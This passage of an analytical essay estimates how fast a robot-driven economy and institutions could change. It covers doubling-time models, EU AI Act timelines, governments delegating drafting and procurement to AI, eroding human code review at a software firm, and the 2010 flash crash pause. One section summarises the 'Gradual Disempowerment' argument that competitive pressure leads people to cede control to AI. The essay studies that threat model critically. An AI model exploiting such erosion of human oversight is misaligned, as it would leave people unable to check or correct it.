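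Davidson and Hadshar then expect doublings to get faster, because manufacturers usually become more efficient as they make more of a product. They calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots. Fewer than 100,000 have been built, so that would be a billionfold increase. On their middle estimate, each thousandfold increase in the number of robots makes doublings ten times faster, so a billionfold increase would shorten a one-year doubling time to a few hours. On their cautious estimate, it would fall to a few days, and on their most aggressive one, to less than a second. No factory could copy itself in less than a second, which shows the risk of extending such a curve across nine powers of ten. They also caution that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly and limit the overall pace.

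The first estimate is more reliable, but it assumes that people reinvest all output. In a discussion of the essay, one of its authors notes that people consume about 80 percent of output today. If that continued, a doubling would take five years instead of one.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses much more detailed data. It starts from official tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. Binder imagines that robots and AI replace all human workers, and calculates how fast the economy could reproduce itself with existing production methods. If labor cost nothing, the economy could double every 1.1 years with today's working schedules. Running every plant around the clock, as in a war, would cut the doubling time only to about 10 months. In his model, wartime urgency speeds growth far less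 than removing the limit on workers does.

Growth is slower with realistic obstacles. Accounting for the cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining and energy, and construction time, the economy doubles every 1.2 years even on a wartime schedule. If people also consume a substantial share of output, doubling takes about 2.2 years. Another objection to robot economies is that land, ore and energy would become scarce. Binder finds that this depends mostly on fuel. Doubling the equipment needed for all mining and drilling lowers the growth rate by about 12 percent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 60 percent. Oil would run short after the economy had grown about fourfold.

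Binder explains the effect of construction delays with a simple equation. Suppose that each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, but that these take τ years to start working. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

A delay therefore loses more potential output when growth is faster, because the machines waiting to be installed could have multiplied more in the meantime. The table gives the doubling times for a moderately productive economy and for one ten times as productive.

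| Delay before new capital works | Doubling time, a = 0.8 | Doubling time, a = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

With a two-year delay, making the machines ten times as productive speeds up growth less than threefold. This resembles Amdahl's law, except that the delay recurs in every generation of machines.

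Today's economy also has too few of the right machines to start growing at these speeds. In the fastest-growing economy modelled in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with about 1 percent now. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double at first, while electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. At its wartime pace, American output would have doubled in about five years. So even by Binder's estimates, growth in the first years of a robot boom would be roughly as fast as in 1942, and would become much faster only later.

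Field's history suggests that a robot boom could lower productivity, whereas Binder's model assumes that each industry keeps its present efficiency. Manufacturers' productivity fell when the war forced them to switch suddenly to new products, and a robot boom would demand an even larger switch. If the losses of 1941 to 1944 were repeated, productivity would be about a tenth lower after three years, which would slow the boom but not come close to stopping it.

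A more basic objection to calculating what machines could do is that people may not allow it. Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder replies to similar doubts that regulation would delay the boom but hardly prevent it, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than the rest. That is a strong incentive, but a government might still refuse if it feared losing control of the robots or if other powerful countries threatened it.

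Even a willing government would take some time to issue permits. In his faster scenarios, Binder assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delays entirely, which neither the War Production Board nor the FDA managed in an emergency. If permits added three months to the six-month delay in the table, the slower economy would double every 15.5 months instead of 14, and the faster one every 4.4 months instead of 3.5. Growth would slow by about a tenth in the first economy and about a fifth in the second.

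## Handing decisions to AI in governments and firms

In the fastest robot booms that Binder models, AI removes regulatory delays altogether. Governments and companies have begun to give AI some of the work that causes such delays, and their experience gives a first idea of how much time this saves. The European Union's AI Act is a useful baseline for how long people take to make a major law and put it into effect.

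### The AI Act and AI doubling times

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The table compares the timing of the Act's later stages with METR's 207-day doubling time for AI time horizons. The last column shows how many times longer time horizons would be at each stage than at the proposal, assuming the trend holds throughout.

| Stage | Date | Days since proposal | Growth in time horizons |
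|---|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 1,198 | 55 |
| Bans on some uses apply | 2 February 2025 | 1,383 | 100 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 1,564 | 190 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, original date | 2 August 2026 | 1,929 | 640 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, new date | 2 December 2027 | 2,416 | 3,300 |
| High-risk systems built into products, new date | 2 August 2028 | 2,660 | 7,400 |

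The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement according to the National Law Review, will start more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed. The dates up to 2025 come from CMS (2026), an international law firm, and the new dates for high-risk systems come from Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog.

A legal duty doesn't become obsolete just because AI improves. A bank can keep records of its lending decisions and check them for discrimination however capable its software is. The EU AI Act's list of dangerous uses is more likely to go out of date. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Act was proposed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

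Making the law took 1,198 days, and putting the stand-alone duties into effect will take another 1,218. Even if AI had helped legislators agree instantly, about half of the wait would have remained. The European Union postponed the duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and national authorities. AI could help experts write the standards and governments staff the authorities, but companies and national standards bodies would still have to agree on the wording of the standards.

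The postponement passed much faster than the original law. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone duties would have started. Over those eight months, a quantity that doubles every 207 days grows 2.3-fold, compared with 55-fold while legislators were making the original law. The EU can evidently legislate within months when the change is narrow and a deadline is close.

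### What governments have delegated

An AI can draft a text, advise an official, make a decision or enforce one. If it only drafts or advises, a person still has to approve the result, so the time needed for approval limits the speed-up, as Amdahl's law describes. That limit disappears when an AI's decision takes effect automatically. If officials have no time to check an AI's advice, the AI is in effect making the decision.

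In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a system in which AI would help research, draft, evaluate and enact laws. The government's Dubai Media Office claimed the system would "accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent". *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, published on Schneier on Security, notes that other countries already used AI to write legislation. The Emirati plan is more ambitious because AI would also regularly suggest changes to existing law, using information from the courts and public services.

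The 70 percent figure is a forecast, and its meaning is unclear. If it means that each law will take 70 percent less time, lawmaking will be 3.3 times as fast, and the steps that AI can shorten must now take up at least 70 percent of the time. If it means that laws will pass at 1.7 times the present rate, each will take 41 percent less time. Either result would be easier to reach in the Emirates than in Brussels, because the Emirates' rulers don't need an elected parliament's consent. Even so, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government's white paper ranks coherent and clear law above "faster law" and provides for human oversight.

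In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini model. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for a draft. He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days instead of months or years. At a demonstration, the presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, which legal and policy experts usually do (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). One employee who attended took this to mean that staff would mostly proofread.

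Nobody has published a measurement of the time saved. The department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it. At the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing.

Even a perfect draft would still have to go through most of the later steps. For a major rule, White House reviewers can take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then usually has 60 days to comment, the reviewers can take another 90 days to review the final version, and the rule normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication, which adds up to 300 days. If drafting used to take a year and now takes 30 days, the total falls from 665 days to 330, making the whole process about twice as fast. These totals leave out the time officials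 need to answer the comments, and any lawsuits. Federal rules must also rest on reasoned decisions, so a quick draft with weak reasons could lead to a court case that takes longer than the time saved in drafting.

Albania appeared to go furthest when Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI called Diella a "minister" in September 2025 and promised that it would rid public purchasing of corruption. Diella had started as a chatbot for online government services. It was now supposed to help draft contract terms, set price limits and check bidders' documents. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, a human expert would review its recommendations at every stage. *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (El País, 2026) quotes Rama as saying that he was not delegating final decisions and that Diella's advantage was processing data quickly. The decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella. It made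 Rama responsible for the virtual minister, DW reports.

A year later, the head of Albania's procurement agency told journalists that the project was still in development. Officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). Albania therefore has no speed-up to measure, and work on the system has itself moved at an institutional pace.

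IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella to do this, but the case shows why bidders might distrust an AI even though it has no friends or relatives. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that when Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, he promised that losing bidders could check the process by hand, and he expected them to want to inspect every page before accepting that the winners deserved to win.

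### A software company that doubled its output

Companies can hand over decisions with fewer formalities. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without a usage limit.

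By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and removed changes that affected all developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at 14 and 18 percent, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

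The increase created far more work for reviewers.

| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the whole company | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the percentages and volumes start from the same months, the number of pull requests that no colleague looked at rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The typical reviewer therefore did no more careful reviewing than before, and the company kept up mainly by letting more changes skip human review. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first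 review to acceptance.

This did not cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. He and his colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, so other firms would probably gain less.

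AI doesn't seem to solve the problem of volume for code reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews with developers, found that 79 percent of respondents used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but only 13 to 23 percent let it generate review comments on its own. Developers who used AI for review still had difficulties with a higher volume, perhaps because those with the most to review were the most likely to turn to AI.

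The company could remove human review because its own managers had set the requirement. A transport department can't drop public comment in the same way, since the public has a legal right to it.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

In financial markets, programs had been making decisions without human approval for years before the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the official findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010), an investment firm's program sold about 35,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of American shares, worth some $1.9 billion, in 13 minutes that afternoon. Few people wanted to buy, so fast trading programs passed contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

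The price then fell by 12.75 points in about half a second, according to a letter from the exchange operator CME. The last 6 points of the fall took five thousandths of a second, too little time for any trader to react. A mechanism that CME had installed before the crash automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices stabilized when trading resumed. CME Group (2010) says the pause let traders enter new orders and change or cancel old ones.

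We can't be sure that prices would have kept falling without the pause. But many individual shares, which had no such pause across all exchanges, went on falling for several minutes. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Regulators soon required a five-minute pause in trading major shares whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes, and later replaced this rule with limits on how far a price could move.

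The five-second pause lasted a thousand times as long as the final 6-point fall, but it was far too short for a committee to discuss anything. People had decided earlier what would trigger a pause, and a computer enforced the rule at machine speed. This works when people can describe a dangerous situation in advance. Explaining what had happened still took human time. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff at the CFTC and SEC, came out 147 days after the crash.

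### Whether competition forces delegation

CME could pause every trader in the contract at once. A trader who stopped alone would have lost business to faster rivals, and some researchers think AI will put companies and governments in the same position. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society even without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile system. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, voters and soldiers. As AI does more of what people used to do, an organization that keeps people involved becomes slower and more expensive than its competitors. Managers therefore delegate more than they would like, and people lose the influence they would need to reverse the change.

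Compounding strengthens this argument. Suppose two firms improve similar products by 2 percent with every release. One releases every four weeks without human review, while the other takes eight weeks because people check everything. After two years the first firm's product is 29 percent better than its rival's, and after five years it is 90 percent better. One serious failure could destroy that lead, but managers would see the lead's effect on sales long before the failure.

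At the company in He and colleagues' study, a check weakened without anyone deciding to abolish it. Developers pursued an executive's target for accepted changes, and careful review became less common as the volume grew. Because the immediate pressure came from that target, the study doesn't show that competitors would have forced the company to do the same.

Competition can also favor slower procedures. If courts make companies pay for the damage their software does, a firm that skips review risks paying damages that its more careful rivals avoid. Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU is pressing it to reduce corruption, which gives Prime Minister Edi Rama a reason to offer tenders that people can check. Such pressure works only where a court, a customer or a larger body can impose it. It is weakest between rival armies, because no authority can stop them all at once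 the way an exchange operator can halt trading.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because AI companies need working courts, power grids and trade in chips. If institutions decayed badly enough to fail ordinary people, they might fail AI companies too. But some governments keep oil exports running while neglecting their citizens, so institutions could also keep serving AI companies while failing ordinary people.

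Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable. They call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation. But if competition erodes human influence within a few years, rules that take as long to make as the AI Act did could come too late.

### Delays that more labor would shorten

Some delays exist because an office has too few people to do the work, while others give people time to object, consent or change their minds. To tell them apart, we can ask what would happen to a delay if the office had ten times as many competent staff.

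| Delay | Effect of ten times the staff | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a transport rule | Much shorter | Deciding what the rule should achieve |
| Writing EU technical standards | Somewhat shorter | Agreement among companies and national bodies |
| Checking bids for a public contract | Much shorter | Losing bidders' chance to challenge the result |
| Public comment on a rule | Hardly any | Hearing about the rule, forming a view and responding |
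| A pause in trading | None | The whole pause |

AI can greatly reduce delays that more staff would shorten, but it can't by itself shorten a mandatory waiting period. EU law, for example, generally makes public buyers wait at least ten days between choosing the winner of a large contract and signing it, so that other bidders can object. Even if an AI compared the bids in a minute, the buyer would still have to wait those ten days. Legislators might cut the wait to five days for bidders with AI lawyers, but a losing company's directors would still have to decide whether to sue.

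Questions of liability also take time. An official who may lose their job over a bad contract has a reason to read it before signing. Albania's opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake, and suggested the programmer. It has since taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court. A government could settle the question quickly by making one minister answerable for every AI decision, but a careful minister would then want time to check those decisions.

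Institutions can sometimes decide without delay if people can appeal afterwards. Exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash because they could return the money. A welfare office could approve claims within seconds and correct mistakes later, although stopping payments that way would be cruel. Mistakes in safety rules are harder to correct. Mike Horton, formerly the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer, compared using Gemini to having "a high school intern" write the regulations, and warned that people would get hurt.

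A delay can have a purpose and still be too long. Opponents of a power line can exhaust its builders with repeated hearings, and a minister may like a slow appeals process because few people will use it. Anyone who defends a waiting period should be able to explain who uses the time and why a shorter period wouldn't be enough.

Removing a shortage of labor can also weaken a procedure whose rules stay the same. Slow drafting limited how many rules an agency could publish, which gave the public a chance to keep up. Zerzan told his colleagues that they wanted "good enough" rules, and added, "We're flooding the zone". If the department published ten times as many rules, each comment period could still last 60 days, but people, like the reviewers at He and colleagues' company, would have much less time for each rule. Citizens' groups could use AI to read the drafts and write their comments, and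 federal agencies already use it to sort comments. Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official in the same department, expects people eventually to do little more than monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

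## Whether the laboratory bias explains slow-moving futures

A writer who imagines an AI future where elections, appeals and comment periods take as long as they do now may have worked out why each takes time, or may have missed how much would change in the meantime. Some authors suspect the second. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that people tend to predict linear change, so society and policymakers risk underestimating how quickly AI will disrupt them. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) repeats the physicist Albert Bartlett's remark that humanity's greatest weakness is its inability to understand the exponential function, and adds that human institutions and emotions are suited to a slow world.

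Applied to imagined futures, the argument has four steps:

1. People who continue an exponential series treat it as roughly linear.
2. Authors make the same mistake about AI.
3. The mistake carries over to politics and culture.
4. The worlds they imagine therefore change too slowly.

### From number series to parliaments

The laboratory evidence for the first step is good for steep growth and weaker for gentler growth. In late March 2020, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, showed people five weekly totals of US cases, the last of them 96,968. On average, participants expected about 270,000 cases nine days later, but there were 341,000. In April, with newer totals ending at 393,782, they expected 752,000, but there were 678,000. Repeating the latest daily increase would have given about 197,000 the first time and 662,000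 the second. The average forecast was above this straight-line projection both times, but it was too low while the epidemic was accelerating and too high once it had begun to slow. The pattern was the same when the researchers presented both series as data from a hypothetical country. However, a third of the people in the first study predicted that a running total would fall, and the researchers excluded them.

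The second step fails for most of the best-known authors. Amodei put "exponential" in the title of a policy essay, and in *AI 2027* the speed of AI research doubles about every seven weeks. Some writers have the opposite habit of assuming exponential growth too readily. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticizes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, for treating such growth as beyond doubt and sometimes as a property of technology itself. An author who thinks technology drives itself may give politics a small role, but the reason would be a theory of history, not a misjudgment of exponential growth.

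AI researchers as a group are more cautious about the technology. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an 80 percent chance after 30 years. These researchers might be treating exponential growth as linear. But that bias would slow the technology in a story before it slowed anything else, so it can't by itself explain stories in which science moves fast and politics moves slowly.

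The third step is the weakest. A laboratory task provides a growth rate, or at least some numbers, so researchers can calculate the size of the error. Nobody has agreed on what to count in a legislature, and no plausible candidate, such as laws passed or hours of debate, has a known doubling time. The interval between elections doesn't grow at all, so a writer who keeps it at four years isn't treating exponential growth as linear.

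An author could also get the pace of politics wrong without misjudging the shape of any curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that if progress by people alone follows a path A(t) and AI speeds this up to A(10t), a decade of progress arrives every year, but the curve keeps its shape. Suppose a parliament passes 100 laws a year and AI lets it pass 1,000. The total number of laws passed grows linearly at either pace. A writer who still imagines 100 laws a year has missed a tenfold speed-up, and a compound-interest test wouldn't reveal the reason for the mistake.

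People's work sometimes does grow more slowly than the computing resources they use. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, find that AI patents and publications double every ten years, while computing resources double about every two, which is about 32-fold growth in a decade. Someone who drew a much flatter curve for patents and publications than for computing would be right.

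There is a little evidence on whether errors about numbers affect opinions about society. Fansher and colleagues found that people who forecast more COVID-19 cases also expected social distancing to last longer, but the rank correlations were only 0.15 and 0.10 in the two studies. With a correlation of 0.15, the person with the higher forecast in a random pair also expects longer distancing about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People with higher forecasts also distanced slightly more in March, but not in April.

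Politics moves quickly in both *Peace Through Prophecy* and *AI 2027*, so the bias can at most explain slow futures, or the slow parts of futures.

### When it is sensible to expect a trend to weaken

People may also guess low because they have learned that growth rarely lasts. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, compared three explanations for low forecasts: people might start from the last value and adjust too little for the trend, be influenced by the other trends they see in the experiment, or expect the growth that is normal in everyday life.

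In the first experiment, people played the adviser to a company. They saw graphs of 50 past sales figures, clicked where they expected the next eight to be, and then saw the right answers. Each completed 20 graphs, and the analysis covered 662 people. The curves followed the formula

y = 50 + 300 × (x/50)^k

plus some random scatter, where y is the height on the screen in pixels and x is the period. With k below 1 the curve flattens, with k equal to 1 it is a straight line, and with k above 1 it steepens. Every curve reaches a height of 350 at period 50. By period 58, the correct height is 359 for k = 0.2, 398 for k = 1 and 454 for k = 2.

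Participants guessed too low on most of the steepening curves but too high on the flattest ones. Adjusting too little from the last point can't fully explain these errors, because it would have produced low guesses on every rising curve. Participants also gave lower forecasts for the same curve when their other graphs were flatter. More scatter increased the errors in both directions.

In the second experiment, participants forecast straight lines for pay, with a bonus for the most accurate. They underestimated steep lines and overestimated shallow ones, and again their forecasts for a given line depended on the others they had seen. Both experiments therefore fitted the idea that people's forecasts shift towards the average of the trends they have seen.

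To rule out the influence of other graphs, Harvey and Reimers showed each person in the third experiment only one. The 965 people whose answers they analyzed still expected straight and steepening trends to weaken, and expected flattening trends to flatten less than they actually did. Because other graphs could not have influenced these answers, Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to the kinds of growth they usually meet.

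Harvey and Reimers think this is often wise, because animal populations, tumors and new technologies commonly follow S-curves. Damping a trend also improves statistical forecasts. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie (1985) tested a method that does this on 1,001 real series, and it beat methods that extended a straight line, particularly over long periods. Each increase it forecasts is a fixed fraction of the one before. If a series last rose by 10 and the fraction is 0.9, the forecast rises by 9, then 8.1, and never by more than 90 in total. Forecasting below the straight line is therefore more accurate on many real series, although someone who did this with the 1975 pollution index would have seemed severely biased.

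But Harvey and Reimers used no exponential curves. Even their steepest curve rises by only about a third over the eight periods that people had to forecast, so the experiments provide little evidence about quantities that grow a thousandfold. The explanation is also disputed. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Tsaneva-Atanasova, Kusev and colleagues, 2018) models the same behavior as people adjusting too little from the average of recent values, which would make it more of a mistake. And a rule that works on the average series can fail badly on an unusual one. Douglas and Verstyuk find that many measures of AI progress have grown at roughly constant percentage rates for long periods, so anyone who damped those trends early would have been wrong for years.

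### The right curve and the wrong consequences

The bias could still affect authors who describe the growth of AI correctly. In *Reducing the Linear Perception of Nonlinearity*, Dutt and Gonzalez (2011) asked 132 adults in Pittsburgh to draw how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere or how marbles build up in a container. The total began at 10 units. Inflow rose steadily from 2 to 10 units over five periods, while outflow stayed at 2, so the correct totals are 10, 12, 16, 22 and 30. More than 93 percent of the drawings of inflow and outflow were right, but participants drew totals that were too low. Their errors were smaller with pictures of containers than with graphs.

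Many people seem to assume that a total has the same shape as the flow into it. Someone who continued the first step, from 10 to 12, in a straight line would reach 18 instead of 30. The participants had the right facts about the flows but misjudged what would follow from them. An author can make the same mistake with AI, although the curve in this example isn't exponential and the participants weren't imagining societies.

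Suppose a drug regulator can decide 100 applications a year. It receives 100 in the first year, and the number doubles every year after that. By the end of the fourth year, 1,100 are waiting, which is eleven years of work. A writer could correctly state that applications double and that the regulator keeps its old pace, yet imagine an office that is only a bit busier. The writer's mistake is leaving out the queue, the lawsuits and the pressure to change the rules, rather than making the regulator too slow.

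This is the best argument that the bias explains slow-moving futures, because it explains how people who understand exponentials can still write futures that change too slowly. It may apply to Amodei, who gave drug approval little attention in 2024 and much more in 2026. But he could also have learned more about regulation, or deliberately left the subject for later.

### Other reasons for a slow future

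*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test because it told forecasters what AI capabilities to assume. In its "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The median economist still forecast annual American growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050. The economists didn't have to project AI's progress, and because they answered with a growth rate, they didn't have to compound anything either.

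The survey also separated disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was about the economic effects, so most of it would remain even if they all accepted the same forecast of AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title, gives the economists' reasons. Some recalled that productivity gains came decades after electricity or computers spread. Others mentioned the years it takes to build power plants and data centers, or expected trade wars and an aging population to offset some of the growth. In the rapid scenario, their 80 percent interval for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent, so they were very uncertain but didn't expect anything close to explosive growth.

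These answers look like reasoned belief in bottlenecks, but the survey may have suggested some of the reasons, since it included a reminder that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay the use of AI. A number of economists also objected that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, which doesn't identify a bottleneck. Someone who expected every trend to weaken would find that objection just as convincing.

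A very late date doesn't necessarily reflect a belief that institutions are slow. In the survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that the second requires economic deployment as well as capability. The 69-year gap probably owes more to asking about "tasks" in one question and "occupations" in the other. The median for full automation had been 2164 in a survey one year earlier, and such a large change doesn't suggest that respondents had calculated the date from any particular delay.

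Some authors may avoid fast change because they dislike where it leads, as Meikle and Bonner argue. In Harvey and Reimers's third experiment, people's forecasts were only about 2.5 pixels higher for a graph labeled as profits than for one labeled as losses, but participants may have expected managers to act against losses. Reluctance might help explain Altman's gentle picture of the 2030s, but it doesn't fit *AI 2027*, in which nearly everyone dies in one ending.

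Contest rules explain even fewer cases, because they restricted only the entrants. The needs of a story apply more widely. Readers have to follow characters who understand their situation and make choices, which is difficult if the law changes every week. But stories also need crises, and a crisis can speed up politics. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

The table gives a judgment of how well each explanation fits. "Possible" means that nothing in the case rules the explanation out, though there is no direct evidence for it.

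| Slow element | Growth bias | Unwelcome implications | Contest rules | Readable story | Belief in bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's limit on the pace of biology, 2024 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Amodei's gradual political change, 2024 | Possible | Possible | No | No | Partly |
| Amodei's slow Congress, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Altman's familiar 2030s | Possible | Possible | No | Possible | No |
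| Great powers still in balance in 2045 (contest) | No | No | Yes | Possible | No |
| Officials slower than the AI in *AI 2027* | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Economists' 3.5 percent growth with rapid AI | Unlikely | Possible | No | No | Yes |
| The public's 2037 date for an eight-hour time horizon | Partly | Possible | No | No | No |

The public's date only partly fits the bias because it is later than even a straight-line projection. Growth bias is hard to rule out for the two vaguer essays because they give no dates or reasons for political change, which leaves almost nothing to check.

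### An experiment to separate the explanations

A search of the preprint server arXiv for work since 2024 found no study that measured both people's exponential growth bias and the pace of the futures they imagined. Psychology journals or older work may contain one. Fansher and colleagues came fairly close by comparing each person's forecasts with their attitudes, but they asked about an epidemic already under way. Meikle studied both compounding and AI, but used different participants for each.

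A suitable experiment could have two sessions. In the first, participants would solve growth problems with a stated rate, without a calculator and with a small reward for accuracy. Their answers would give each person a bias score, such as the θ in the savings model, which is low for people who linearise. They would also continue graphs with no stated rule, which would measure trend damping, and draw totals as in Dutt and Gonzalez's study.

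A week later, participants would all read the same account of what AI can do in each year from 2030 to 2040, so that nobody could make their future slower by assuming slower AI progress. They would write a page about life in that decade, then assign dates to a fixed list of events, such as the first major change to unemployment insurance or the first court to let an AI decide small claims. The pace of each person's future would be measured by the average delay between an AI advance and the social change that follows it. Because the list is fixed, the result wouldn't depend on which events participants chose to write about.

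The researchers would also randomly assign participants to different conditions. Half would get a short lesson on compounding before writing, and the rest an equally long lesson on something else. Some would read that the changes will mostly benefit people like them, and others that the changes will mostly do harm. Some would write a story and others a list of forecasts. Some in each of these two groups would also be given a rule that the great powers stay at peace. Some participants would learn that a new law has cut drug approval from seven years to one.

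| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Growth bias | People with low θ write slower futures, and the lesson on compounding speeds them up |
| Right curve, wrong consequences | People who draw totals too low describe shorter queues and less conflict, whatever dates they give |
| Trend damping | People who flatten the graphs write slower futures, even if they compound well at a stated rate |
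| Unwelcome implications | Futures are slower when the changes do harm |
| Contest rules | Borders and alliances change less under the peace rule, while other dates stay the same |
| Readable story | Stories are slower than lists |
| Belief in bottlenecks | The new law brings forward events that depend on drug approval and leaves the others alone |

Several of these results could appear together, and their sizes would show which explanation matters most. If θ and pace had a correlation of 0.15, the researchers would need about 350 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and probably more to compare the randomly assigned groups.

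A correlation alone wouldn't show that the bias causes slow-moving futures, because people who estimate compound growth well may also know more about government or have read more about AI. Randomly assigning the lesson on compounding avoids this problem, but participants may guess that the researchers want faster futures. To check for this, the list could include the 2036 US presidential election, whose date is set by law. Anyone who gives it an earlier date after the lesson is probably responding to what they think the researchers want.

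The participants would also be ordinary people, whereas the futures that started this dispute come from a few specialists. These specialists could take the first test in half an hour, but many of them write about exponential growth for a living, so their scores might be too similar to explain why some imagine faster political change than others do.
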